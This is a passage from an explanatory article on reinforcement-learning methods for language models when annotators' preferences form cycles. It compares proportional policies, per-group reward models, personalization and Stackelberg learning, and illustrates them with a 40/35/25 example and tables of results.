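The proportional policy is slightly easier to beat than the equilibrium. In the 40/35/25 example, always giving A beats the proportional policy 52.75 percent of the time, while no policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time. The difference is larger when one response has majority support against all the others, because a proportional policy still gives other responses some of the time. A parameter in the method lets developers move gradually toward always giving the majority's choice, but no rule can always give that choice and also guarantee every group a share.

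Near-duplicates are a more serious problem for language models. If the chatbot has two wordings of A and annotators split evenly between them, each wording has a limit of 0.40. The limits now sum to 1.4, so the two wordings together get 57 percent instead of 40. The equilibrium would still give A a total of 50 percent.

Proportionality reduces the reward for lying. Under the preference game, an annotator who ranked the responses B, C, A could raise both B and C by claiming to prefer C to B. If one annotator in a hundred tells the same lie under the proportional policy, B falls from 35.0 to 34.7 percent, C rises from 25.0 to 25.7 and A falls from 40.0 to 39.6. The lie benefits the annotator only if they prefer C to A nearly half as strongly as they prefer B to A.

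#### Results on films and language models

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. The policy beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF and 77 percent for NLHF. But with the policy, every group got at least 49 percent of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave at least one group nothing. The policy's win rate is lower because it recommends films that most people like less.

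With language models the benefit was smaller. On real prompts, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the trained models' answers by group. The baseline was direct preference optimization, which trains the policy under the Bradley-Terry assumption without a separate reward model. When groups preferred different styles, the method raised the portion of its share that the worst-served group received from 38 to 50 percent and lowered the win rate by less than a point. When groups differed in expertise, the worst-served group received 14 percent of its share, compared with 13 percent under the baseline. The researchers note that errors in classifying answers may hide some of the effect.

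### Several reward models and personalization

A proportional draw still often gives people an answer meant for somebody else. In the 40/35/25 population, it gives users their first choice 34.5 percent of the time, the same rate as the preference game. The two methods always tie on this measure when three groups form Condorcet's cycle.

Developers can do better by finding out what each user wants. Each of the three groups has a consistent ranking, so if developers fit a separate reward model to each group, no model has to represent a cycle. The chatbot then only has to work out which group the user belongs to. It can start by asking users to compare A with B and giving them the one they prefer. Of the 65 who prefer A, 40 rank it first, so this one question gives 75 percent of users their first choice. A second question, comparing A with C, identifies everyone's first choice.

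Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to build such models. Developers can cluster annotators by demographics or by their answers, then fit one reward model per cluster. They can also skip the clustering and search for a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the pooled table. This method can reproduce only cycles that a group of individually consistent people could produce, and its models may not correspond to real groups, because different populations can produce the same table. With several models, developers can offer a user several answers, combine the answers into one that most people accept, or let the user pick a perspective.

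Personalization goes further and treats each user as having their own reward function. No user labels enough responses to train their own reward model, so these methods describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward components, and estimate them from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. In an answer giving job advice, it suits the tone better than the account of employment law.

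### Users who can ask again

A user who dislikes an answer can often request another, so the order of responses matters as well as their probabilities. Pásztor and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. The first policy, the Leader, gives a response, and the second, the Follower, sees it and tries to give one that annotators prefer. Because the Follower sees the response, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing.

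In the 40/35/25 population, the Leader gives A, because the largest majority against A is smaller than the largest against B or C. The Follower responds to A with C, and to C with B if the user asks again. The next table gives the chance that a user has seen their favourite after one, two or three responses, assuming the other methods make a new draw for each response.

| Method | Responses | One | Two | Three |
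|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference game | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 34.5% | 55% | 69% |
| Proportional policy | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | 34.5% | 57% | 71% |
| Stackelberg learning | A, then C, then B | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Fixed list | A, then B, then C | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Stackelberg learning does much better than repeated draws, mainly because it never repeats itself within the first three responses. But a fixed list does better still at the second response. The Follower gives C because 60 percent of all annotators prefer it to A. If users keep asking until they see their favourite, however, those who wanted A have already stopped. The remaining 60 percent are made up of 35 percent who want B and 25 percent who want C, so training the second response on everybody's preferences fits it to the wrong group.

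#### What the second response adds in practice

Pásztor and colleagues use a single language model as both the Leader and the Follower. They get the Follower's response by showing the model its first answer and asking for a better one. In tests with a small Qwen model, the Leader's responses were about as good as those from NLHF, and the Follower's beat the Leader's 60.5 percent of the time. The judge was the preference model they had used in training. Training for the second role mattered, because the NLHF model did not improve its own answers when asked, and the RLHF model made its answers worse.

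These gains may not come from cycles. A second draft can be better than a first, and if one response beats all others, a perfect Leader would give it immediately. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.6 percent, against 35.0 for the Leader, but it followed precise instructions only 61.9 percent of the time, against 71.7. A user who asks for exactly three bullet points might therefore prefer the first draft. The Follower also gets no information about what the user disliked, which a real user could supply in a sentence.

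### What each method needs to know

Several of these remedies use information that a pooled table doesn't record.

| Method | What it needs besides the pooled table |
|---|---|
| Targeted relabelling | Trusted labels and the text of each comparison |
| Mixture of rankings | Many answers from the same chooser |
| Blackwell winner | A verdict on each criterion |
| Reward models for known groups | Which annotator gave each label |
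| Personalization | Labels linked to people, and some choices from the user |
| Proportional policy | Nothing |
| Stackelberg learning | Nothing for training; a user who can ask again |
| Preference game | Nothing |

The best practical defence of the preference game is that it can work with one anonymous label per comparison. Many datasets have only that, and developers can't find out afterwards who gave each label. If annotators choose by a Bradley-Terry model, the game also limits lost satisfaction, and Gölz and colleagues showed that this limit is essentially the best possible with such labels. The proportional policy and Stackelberg learning can use the same data, but neither has this guarantee.

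The defence is weaker for developers who are still collecting data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is, given certain assumptions about people's preferences. If the annotators behind the 40/35/25 table are three groups with fixed rankings, 40 percent will say that they prefer both A to B and B to C. If they are identical people who each draw a new ranking for every choice, 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49 percent, will. The pooled table is the same in both cases, but asking about 130 annotators both questions would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Developers would have to ask each annotator one more question and record which annotator gave each answer.
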